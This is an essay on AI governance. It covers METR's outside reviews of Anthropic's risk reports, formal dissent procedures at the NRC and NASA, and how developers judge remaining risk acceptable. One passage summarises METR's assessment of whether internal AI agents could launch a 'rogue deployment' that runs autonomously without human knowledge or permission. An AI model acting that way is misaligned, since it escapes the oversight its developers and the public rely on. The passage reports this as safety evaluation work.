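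| The survey's title and wording may have nudged employees towards ruling out the threshold | Minor | Yes |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Yes |
| The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the Risk Report left out that word | Minor | No |

The objection about answer options seriously weakens the survey. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job within three months, they would all have chosen the lowest option. Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk.

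The follow-up makes this worse because it gave employees who had overestimated the model a chance to reconsider, but not those who had underestimated it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR's objection about speed looks especially strong in hindsight. The objection was that progress could become much faster if AI ran all the experiments, even if people still chose the research direction. In November 2026, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress. Asking only whether a model could replace researchers would not have measured that rate.

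METR finished both versions of the review on April 27. The original assessed the report as it stood, while the update assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the employee who hadn't answered and add the word "modest". METR (2026) recommends reading the original. Both versions find that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The expected corrections made the description of the survey more accurate without strengthening the survey as evidence.

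The count of negative answers also shows how much a reviewer depends on asking for details. In March, METR wrote that all five employees changed their answers after the follow-up. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the original Risk Report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important scientific field. This evidence makes the conclusion more believable, but it came after the release, so it can't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February. Anthropic did have some unpublished evidence, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

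METR suggested that future surveys include more employees, use neutral wording, and let respondents give any percentage or at least choose an option such as "less than 1 per cent". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which might give earlier warning of acceleration. These changes would have been most useful for newer models. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic's strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February argument nor the review covered.

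### Anthropic's rules for external review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report meets both of two conditions. It must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold, and its public version must omit so much that people can't meaningfully assess the conclusions.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's November announcement satisfies the first condition. The company said it had met the threshold, but the rule refers to a model that crosses it, and Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below it. If Anthropic interprets the rule literally, its next Risk Report may not need a review. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists external review among its plans for this threshold, but notes in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments from other sections and documents. Anthropic could settle the question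 by commissioning a review anyway.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, after consulting its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The reviewer must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, and must have incentives to be candid. For example, Anthropic shouldn't choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

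Outside reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it. Anthropic can remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it can divide the sections among several reviewers. The reviewers assess whether the report has enough information and sound reasoning, and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They also identify where they disagree with the report and how the risk could be reduced.

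Anthropic asks the outside reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. That may be tight, as METR's three reviews took 69, 21 and 52 days from receiving the material to finishing. The reviewer would also still be working after the executives had approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may require this later.

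Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. This is a clear improvement over the terms for the Opus 4.6 report and the automated-research section, when Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's reviews, although it didn't use that right. Anthropic let METR tell people that those reviews were under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had never appeared.

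According to Anthropic's list of policy updates, the LTBT has also been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report since version 3.2 took effect on April 29, 2026. This could make up for the narrow mandatory rule, because the LTBT doesn't have to wait for a model to cross a threshold. But it can ask for a private review, and the public might then never see the findings.

The LTBT did not request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report, according to thezvi and The Next Web. thezvi thinks it should request one next time. The case for one was good in August, because Anthropic had just disclosed the gap in its biology classifiers and raised its earlier risk rating. The report included a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer.

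METR's review of the August report came almost 12 weeks later and covered only the section on automated research, not the one on biological weapons. METR had said in its earlier review that it lacked expertise on biological weapons, so the LTBT would need to find someone else to examine that part of Anthropic's argument.

### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR built its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of commenting on an argument written by a company. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI.

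METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might attempt a rogue deployment, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to become a bigger problem within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

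This approach has an important advantage over reviewing a developer's report because METR could choose the question and include the companies' unreleased models. The assessment also wasn't tied to a launch, so it could cover risks that arise while employees use a model internally.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each decided which of its confidential information METR could make public. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that the final report leaves out some interesting supporting details.

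Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could also leave without METR disclosing the departure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked the findings. If companies with worse problems are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

METR says that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. This suggests that METR may have applied a stricter standard to criticism than to praise, although leaving out poorly supported claims is good practice. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but such comparisons would have helped a customer or regulator identify the least careful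 company.

### OpenAI's optional advice and the embedded evaluators

OpenAI's commitment to outside review is looser than Anthropic's. Anthropic has named some circumstances in which it must have a review, while OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it doesn't have to get a second opinion on a safety argument. In practice, OpenAI has given outsiders considerable access. It took part in METR's four-company assessment, and METR used a similar checklist of assumptions when it tested GPT-5. But OpenAI could stop giving this access without breaking a promise.

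In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside experts work within the company as embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale, in an embedded red-teaming exercise that one of its employees started with METR. METR discussed some of the findings in its four-company report.

Embedded evaluators could find problems that outside reviewers don't know to ask about. METR asked detailed questions about Anthropic's reports, but none of the reports mentioned that the contractor platforms had no classifiers. Someone working inside the company might have noticed. Embedded evaluators would still need the company's permission, and they might come to share its assumptions. The pledges would be worth much more if evaluators could see a model before the company decides to use it and could publish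 their concerns without the company's approval.

### How much outside review has changed

METR's reviews made Anthropic's reports more accurate. They led Anthropic to re-examine how it had trained its models and to correct its account of the survey. They also made public some information that Anthropic had shared only in correspondence, such as the survey's leading wording. For the pilot, METR could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction, which outsiders could not otherwise have known.

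It's harder to find a case in which a review changed a decision about a model. Anthropic had already released the models when METR finished each of the three reviews, and METR never disagreed with the conclusion about the level of risk. So nobody knows what Anthropic would do if a reviewer told it that a model was too dangerous. METR came close to disagreeing over the automated-research section, where it found the published evidence inadequate, but it accepted the conclusion based on later evidence.

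Reviewing a model after release lets the reviewer see how it behaves in use, and METR relied on such evidence for both of its reviews involving Opus 4.6. But the public bore the risk for weeks or months while that evidence accumulated. It is also weak evidence about rare disasters, because a model could go months without causing a major incident and still be dangerous if someone misused it.

METR also relied heavily on Anthropic's good faith. If Anthropic had wanted to mislead METR, it could have left out a document or summarised a conversation selectively, and METR would have had little chance of noticing. Anthropic seems to have cooperated, and it volunteered facts that weakened its own case. Stronger checks will matter more when an unfavourable review could stop a major launch.

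Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers cover money and personal relationships, but METR's own account suggests that access can create a conflict of interest too. A reviewer who needs a company's cooperation to do the work has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay them. The LTBT's power to approve reviewers helps, although it can only approve or reject the candidates Anthropic proposes. Using several reviewers would help more, since a company would find it harder to punish one for criticism if the others had reached similar conclusions.

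Some members of the US Congress have pressed Anthropic to give a review more weight. Anthropic had agreed to let METR independently review three incidents involving its models. In a letter about the incidents, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the members ask whether Anthropic will put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR has finished, and whether it will publish METR's findings in full. Version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to wait for a reviewer before it trains or deploys a model.

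## How is disagreement put on record?

A dissent record is a written objection to a decision from someone who worked on it, kept with the decision-maker's reply. Reviewers look for faults because a developer has asked them to, but a dissent can also come without being asked for, such as from a tester who thinks her colleagues have misread her results.

Suppose a biologist who worked on Heron, the invented model from earlier, rejects the claim that a beginner would need the model's help repeatedly over several weeks. A useful record would contain:

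- **The claim she disputes**, copied from the safeguards report.
- **Her reasons:** she watched two people in the trial get past the hardest step after a single answer.
- **What she wants instead:** a second trial with 20 people before release.
- **The reply:** the safety officer writes that both people had laboratory experience, and explains why he will not wait for another trial.
- **Who can read it:** the executives before they sign, the board, and everyone with access to the safeguards report.

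The executives then read the objection in the biologist's own words, rather than a note that some staff had concerns. The safety officer has to give a reason that other people can check. If someone later misuses Heron in the way the biologist feared, the company can find out what it knew at the time.

Managers can also use old records to judge how seriously to take new objections. Suppose staff file 20 dissents in three years and four turn out to be right. If managers had given each one a 1 per cent chance of being right, they were far too confident. Without the records, people would disagree about how often dissenters had been right, because some would remember only the four correct dissents and others only the rest.

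### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has one procedure for objecting to drafts and another for challenging settled positions. The NRC's *Draft Management Directive 10.158* (2006) introduced the first, called non-concurrence, across the agency that November.

Before the NRC issues a document, the responsible staff sign to show that they agree with it. Under the agency's current rules (NRC, 2020), the document's author, a contributor or a reviewer can refuse to sign and fill in a form that gives their reasons, describes the likely effect on the agency's mission and proposes alternatives. A coordinator and the employee then agree on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for managers to answer an easier objection than the one the employee raised.

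An employee who asks for a written evaluation must get one, with enough detail for an independent reader to understand the decision. The form goes back to everyone who has to sign the document, and those who have already signed can withdraw their agreement. The agency normally can't issue the document until a manager senior to the person signing it has approved the response. An objection can therefore delay a document, but the employee can't veto it and still has to carry out any work that follows from the decision.

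The NRC keeps every form as an official record, even if the employee drops the objection. When a document goes to the agency's commissioners, the form goes with it. Managers decide whether to publish a form, though anyone can request it under freedom of information law.

Employees can also ask to be taken off the list of people who must agree, and the official copy then doesn't mention them. Their supervisor has to tell the person signing the document about the disagreement, but nobody has to answer it in writing. A full set of signatures is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

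### Challenging a settled position

The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme covers positions the agency has already adopted. To file an opinion, an employee or contractor must identify the position, explain what is wrong with it and how much that matters for safety, assess what could happen if the agency keeps the position, and propose alternatives (NRC, 2023). Anyone who wants confidentiality can file through a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate, but the programme doesn't accept anonymous opinions.

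A panel of experts, normally three, reviews the opinion. One is usually chosen from a list the employee can provide. Panel members shouldn't have authority over the employee and, as far as possible, shouldn't have helped form the disputed position. They are also meant to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives, which keeps the review focused on the argument.

The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. This is the weakest part of the design, because the person judging the objection may have a stake in rejecting it. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them, but contractors can't appeal.

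The NRC aims to decide a dispute within 135 business days. The employee then has 15 business days to appeal, and the NRC aims to decide the appeal within another 77. A dispute that uses all of this time lasts 227 business days, or almost 11 months. The case file includes the original opinion, the panel's report, the decision and its reasons, and any appeal.

### The Diablo Canyon case

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. In 2011, the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported that three nearby faults could shake the ground significantly harder than the plant's safe-shutdown design assumed. In his *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the NRC staff's response conflicted with the agency's own requirements and the plant's licence.

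The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* describes two problems that Peck found. The company hadn't fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the recently discovered Shoreline fault could damage vital parts of the plant, and its evaluations of related issues used methods that the NRC didn't accept. According to New Times, a local newspaper, Peck filed the opinion on July 19, 2013, and argued that the plant should close while it went through a licence amendment. The NRC and the company held that the existing licence covered the strongest shaking the fault could produce.

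An NRC memo shows that Peck's opinion went to the head of the agency's reactor regulation office. A review panel ruled against Peck, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck had asked the agency to make the opinion public, but outsiders learned of it only when the Associated Press reported on it that August. Emails dated September 10, almost 14 months after the filing, show NRC staff hurrying to publish the case file because they expected "a lot of public interest" (NRC, 2014).

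Friends of the Earth (2014), in *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety*, accused the agency of suppressing the report for more than a year. Yet Peck (2014), in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. Both accounts may be partly right, because an agency can seriously consider an employee's concerns without telling the public that the dispute exists.

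Peck's written argument was also narrower than a call for closure might suggest. In the summary published in the Santa Barbara Independent as *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, he reported no immediate or significant safety issue, but worried that running a plant outside the conditions in its licence reduces the margin for error. Readers can use a written record to correct people who exaggerate a dissent as well as people who would like to ignore it.

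### NASA and the launch of STS-121

NASA strengthened its dissent procedures after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had suspected that foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing at launch and had asked for images, but managers did not pursue the request.

Under NASA's formal dissent process, people who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. For a review, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The next level of management decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records. The joint account shows the decision-maker which facts nobody disputes, which is an advantage over the NRC's form.

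In June 2006, NASA held a readiness review for STS-121, the second shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded "no-go". They thought foam could still come off part of the fuel tank and wanted NASA to redesign that part first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, so the main risk was to the vehicle and the shuttle programme. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because they also believed the crew could return safely. The shuttle launched on July 4 and landed without serious damage.

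The safe landing is little evidence that Griffin was right. If the chance of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 50, which most people would consider alarming, the flight would still have gone well 98 per cent of the time.

But the record shows that Griffin and the two officials agreed that foam was a hazard and that the crew had a way to survive it. They disagreed about whether to risk the vehicle. A similar record at an AI company would show whether an executive rejected a tester's evidence or accepted it and decided to take the risk.

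### Do these systems change decisions?

Peck and the two NASA officials all failed to change the decision, but famous cases aren't a fair sample, because a dissent that succeeds usually leads to a better document and no news story. At the NRC, if managers fix a draft and the employee then agrees to it, the final version doesn't show that anyone objected. The NRC could measure how often dissents succeed by using the forms, which record whether the employee ended up agreeing, agreed with some of the changes but still objected, or withdrew.

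The NRC has more evidence that staff worry about using the system. Its rules for both procedures cite a June 2018 study as one reason they were revised. The study looked at reprisals and their "chilling effect", in which staff keep quiet for fear of punishment. The citation shows that the agency took the problem seriously, but not how many people had kept quiet.

The NRC inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expect from the process and explain it clearly to staff. In a later improvement project, the NRC gathered concerns about the system and wrote recommendations to address the most common ones. The NRC forbids reprisals, says managers shouldn't hold staff accountable for delays caused by a non-concurrence, and tells managers to consider rewarding people whose dissent proves valuable.

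These measures haven't ended the debate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop where former commissioners, NRC staff and others spent part of one of its four sessions on improving both dissent procedures. The report advises the agency to match its response to an objection's importance for safety. Even with detailed rules, staff need to believe that managers will listen and won't punish them for objecting.

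### What Anthropic and OpenAI provide

Anthropic gives staff a way to criticise a Risk Report but no formal right to dissent from it. Their comments go to the executives who approve the report, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Nobody has to answer the comments in writing, so the board could read a serious objection without learning why the executives rejected it.

Anthropic has firmer rules for complaints that someone has broken the policy. It must investigate each complaint promptly, document its findings and protect the employee who complained from retaliation. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one board member must receive it. But an employee who thinks a risk is "moderate" when the risk report rates it "low" has no violation to report. The NRC separates misconduct from disagreement more usefully. It sends allegations of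 misconduct to its inspector general and reserves its dissent procedures for disagreements about the work.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This is a valuable last resort, but going public is much harder than attaching a page to a report, and most disagreements about evidence don't warrant it.

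Anthropic asks outside reviewers to identify any key claims they reject and to say whether redacted material matters to the disagreement. This gives them a more clearly defined way to record disagreement than staff have. Anthropic could ask its staff the same questions and include their answers in the Risk Report, with redactions if necessary.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to bring "a diversity of perspectives" to the evidence and give the company's leadership a rationale for its recommendations. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, but its framework has no rule about recording the views of members who disagree with the chair's final decision. Suppose four of seven members think a model's safeguards are good enough and three don't. OpenAI could record only the majority's reasoning and still follow the framework, and the chief executive might never learn that three members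 disagreed.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about how it implements its framework, as well as about possible violations. This is broader than Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches, and it might cover a complaint that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had misjudged the evidence. In the framework, OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible violations, but it doesn't promise a written answer to a disagreement about judgement.

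OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training come closer to the NRC's approach because they require a response to written criticism. But a senior reviewer who has serious doubts and decides not to veto may leave no record of them.

### Published minority views

Anthropic published internal disagreement when it released its Alignment Stress-Testing Team's critique with its 2025 pilot sabotage report. But the team accepted the report's conclusion, and Anthropic has yet to show that it would publish the objections of a colleague who thought a model was too dangerous to release.

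The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how a minority view can disappear from the record. Five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, but outsiders learned this from METR's reviews because Anthropic's count did not show it. The employees who changed their minds may have had good reasons, but readers could have better judged whether they did if Anthropic had published both sets of answers.

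A developer can admit that an assessment is uncertain without recording whether its experts disagreed. Suppose ten experts each think there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. In another group of ten, four are sure that it has and six are sure that it hasn't. The average is 40 per cent in both groups, but in the second, some people may have seen evidence that the others missed. When Anthropic called its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 "uncertain", readers couldn't tell from that word whether the assessors shared the same doubt or disagreed with each other.

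### The systems compared

| | NRC: non-concurrence | NRC: differing opinion | NASA: formal dissent | Anthropic | OpenAI: SAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to file | Authors, contributors and reviewers of a draft | Most employees and contractors | People involved in the decision | No formal dissent; staff can comment or report breaches | No formal dissent; staff can raise concerns |
| Written answer | Yes, if the employee asks | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
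| Further review | A differing opinion, once the document is out | Executive director or commissioners; employees only | Up to the administrator | None specified | None specified |
| Preservation | Official record, including dropped objections | Official record | Project record | Feedback goes to the board and LTBT; no stated rule on keeping it | SAG's decision and reasoning; no rule on minority views |
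| Publication | At managers' discretion, or on request under the law | At managers' discretion, or on request under the law | On request under the law | Not required | Not required |

The duty to answer dissent is the most important difference, and it would be easy to adopt. Anthropic already collects comments before the executives sign, so it could require them to answer any comment that its author marks as a dissent. OpenAI could do the same by letting each SAG member attach a dissent to the recommendation. The chief executive would still make the final decision at both companies.

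### Arguments against formal records

Lawyers may worry that a written warning will be used in court after an accident as evidence that the company knew about the danger. The risk is real, and probably greater for a company selling shares to the public than for a government agency. But the same warning may already exist in emails and chat messages, often without a considered reply. A record that includes the reply at least lets the company show that it took the objection seriously. The company can also keep a record without publishing it and have lawyers check what it releases, as the NRC does for files that contain legal advice.

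Formal records might also make people less frank. Staff may keep half-formed doubts to themselves if they expect to see them in a file, and managers may become defensive. To limit this, the NRC expects informal discussion first, doesn't require notes, and lets the employee decide whether to file a formal dissent. This protects ordinary conversation fairly well, but managers may treat the absence of a formal dissent as agreement when staff may have been too busy or too worried to file one.

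Delay is a more practical problem for AI developers. The NRC's full timetable of almost 11 months is far too long for a company that replaces its flagship model every two or three months, but its shorter steps would fit better. The NRC normally expects employees to submit a non-concurrence form within five business days of saying they will object, and it gives itself ten business days after screening a differing opinion to try to settle it informally. A developer could use similar limits and delay a release only if the dissent challenges a claim that the safety argument depends on. For smaller disputes, it could release the model on time and answer the dissent afterwards.

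## How is the remaining risk judged acceptable?

NASA Administrator Michael Griffin and the two officials who opposed the launch of the space shuttle mission STS-121 agreed on the main facts but not on whether to fly. AI developers face the same kind of decision after testing a model and its safeguards, and better measurements can't always settle it.

Suppose two executives both believe that a model has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of helping someone kill thousands of people. One thinks the medical research the model will speed up justifies the risk, while the other thinks a company has no right to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. Neither has misread the evidence. Most of the people at risk are neither customers nor shareholders, so the company has no easy way of asking for their consent.

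### The standards in use

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can deploy a model at the High level only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each safeguard, staff choose a way to measure how well it works and set an "efficacy threshold". These thresholds are the closest the framework comes to a pass mark, but it gives no figures for them. Staff could also set a sensible threshold for every safeguard without deciding how much risk may remain once all the safeguards are in place.

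When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the company had not stated a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because the framework describes many kinds of evidence but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm or insist on 1 in a million. Its earlier rule was a little clearer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how staff did the work.

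In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to consider the scale and probability of harm and to add "appropriate safety margins". Its only example of a margin is precautionary classification, which helps decide which safeguards a model needs but not how much risk may remain once they are in place.

Anthropic's policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic rates risk in words such as "very low" and "low" but doesn't define these levels. When it raised its February 2026 rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether its estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

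Anthropic also has to explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. It sets no rule for weighing the two, and it earns money from the models whose benefits it is judging. Still, an explicit argument about benefits is easier to challenge than a bare finding that safeguards are sufficient.

The EU Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to set criteria in advance for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must define measurable risk tiers in its framework, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justify how it will use them. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it can't simply proceed.

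Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a developer to loosen them after seeing a model's results. But the developer still chooses the criteria, and a tier that describes what a model can do doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable after safeguards. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four risk areas, but its published tiers don't include probabilities.

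### How much a word can cover

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 50 people a year seriously try to use Heron to make a biological weapon. One in 100 gets the necessary help past the safeguards, 1 in 10,000 of those goes on to carry out an attack, and an attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is:

50 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0.5 a year

Without the last number, the calculation gives the chance of an attack, about 1 in 20,000 a year. The developer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about both the share that gets past the safeguards and the chance of success afterwards.

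| Case | Gets past the safeguards | Then succeeds | Chance of an attack in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.005 |
| Central | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 50 |

The pessimistic result is 10,000 times the optimistic one. An executive could call the risk "low" in all three cases without misusing the word, since most people would call a 1 in 200 chance low.

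Errors this large are realistic. An overlooked way around the classifiers, like Anthropic's contractor platforms, can greatly increase the share of requests that get through. The chance that an attack then succeeds is even harder to estimate because such attacks are so rare that experts have little evidence to draw on.

The central estimate can also understate the expected harm. If all three cases are equally likely, the average is about 17 deaths a year, or 34 times the central figure, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimistic case. An executive deciding whether to accept the risk therefore needs to know both the experts' best guess and how bad the harm could plausibly be.

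Numbers like these can look more precise than they are, so a developer shouldn't publish 0.5 deaths a year as though it had measured it. It could instead publish a range for each input and define "low", for example as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The ranges would also show where experts disagree. If they disagree mainly about what happens after an attacker gets help, a laboratory study would be more useful than another test of the classifiers.

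### A military rule for who may accept a risk

The US Department of Defense uses a standard called MIL-STD-882E to manage hazards in aircraft, weapons and other systems. Engineers rate how severe an accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is, from frequent to improbable, with a separate level for hazards they have eliminated. A matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high.

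The level of risk determines who can accept it, and that person must do so before anyone is exposed to the hazard. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. The executive in charge of a group of programmes decides whether to accept a serious risk, and the top acquisition official of the military service or agency decides on a high one. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree to any serious or high risk.

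An attack that killed 10,000 people would count as catastrophic. If we use the example probabilities in the standard and count over one year, the three cases for Heron come out like this:

| Case | Probability level | Risk level | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| Central | Remote | Serious | Executive over several programmes |
| Pessimistic | Occasional | High | Top acquisition official |

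Three risks that an executive could have called "low" would therefore go to three different people. Under this matrix, a catastrophic hazard is never a low risk unless someone has eliminated it. Anthropic uses "low" on a different scale, so the labels aren't directly comparable, but the standard at least defines its own label.

AI developers couldn't adopt the matrix unchanged. Its catastrophic category starts at a single death or a $10 million loss, so it doesn't distinguish a plane crash from a pandemic. Its "remote" probability category, which runs from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million, is also too broad for harms this large.

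The military rule that a larger risk needs a more senior signature would be easier to borrow. It stops a manager facing a deadline from accepting a serious risk alone. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the same executives can accept a risk of any size. Anthropic's rule on board approval depends on whether the argument relies on marginal risk, not on the risk's size. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board to approve any deployment above a certain level of capability, which would be closer to the military approach. Staff might then be tempted to rate a risk just below the level that needs a more senior signature, so someone independent would have to check the ratings.

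### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk, with its safeguards in place, can be much larger than the marginal risk it adds to what other models already pose. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker who can't use Heron will use the rival's. Heron's marginal risk could then be close to zero even if its absolute risk is high.

People who favour an absolute standard can point out that every developer could make this argument at once. Suppose ten companies sell similar models that together lead to 200 deaths a year. If one withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, and about 200 people would still die. Each company could truthfully say that its model adds almost no deaths, even though the ten models together lead to all 200.

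The baseline can also rise gradually. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, no single release looks like a large increase. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

The argument for considering marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own models. If dangerous help is already available elsewhere, restricting Heron inconveniences honest users and may not prevent any harm. Anthropic's worry that less careful developers would set the pace of AI development during a pause is a separate argument that needs different evidence. A developer can compare its model's abilities with a rival's, but it can only forecast how competitors and governments would respond to a pause.

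The argument from available alternatives is most convincing when a developer is catching up with a model that anyone can download. It gives little support to a company whose new model can do something dangerous that no other model can.

Both companies' frameworks let them take marginal risk into account. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's release, it must "rigorously confirm" that the rival lacks comparable ones. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, so it can't merely match the weakest safeguards on the market, but its minimum still depends on what the least careful company does.

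OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group accepted more risk because that baseline was high, the framework wouldn't clearly require OpenAI to say so publicly.

Anthropic has broadened its clause since 2023. GovAI recounts that Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version replaced this with the broader exception for competitors that remained in version 2.2. Before version 3.0, Anthropic planned on strong protections that it could reduce if competitors' protections lagged behind. It now plans on weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

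Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it doesn't commit to delaying a model in the meantime.

Anthropic has committed to acknowledging in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. It is required to analyse competitors' safeguards and the benefits of proceeding only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be "high" and relies partly on the argument that its own model adds little to that risk. Anthropic hasn't defined "high", and if it called the industry-wide risk moderate, it could cite competitors' weaker safeguards without providing the full analysis.

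GovAI sees some advantage in the change, because keeping both the promise to pause and the exception for competitors would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI prefers openness about the company's constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But it warns that if the company admits to unacceptable risk in a report while defending deployment, the report won't provoke the reaction that a pause would. Openness is therefore a good substitute for the old promise only if someone outside the company can act on what the company admits.

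Some developers have slowed down despite competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether rivals applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. These pauses show that a leading developer can withstand a temporary slowdown, but not that it could withstand the much longer halt that an absolute standard might require.

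A company would lose less by such a halt if all companies followed a common standard. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They didn't specify who would enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Companies would need a measure they could check before they could rely on each other to hold back.

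### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work, so that defenders would have a head start. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and GovAI notes that version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations.

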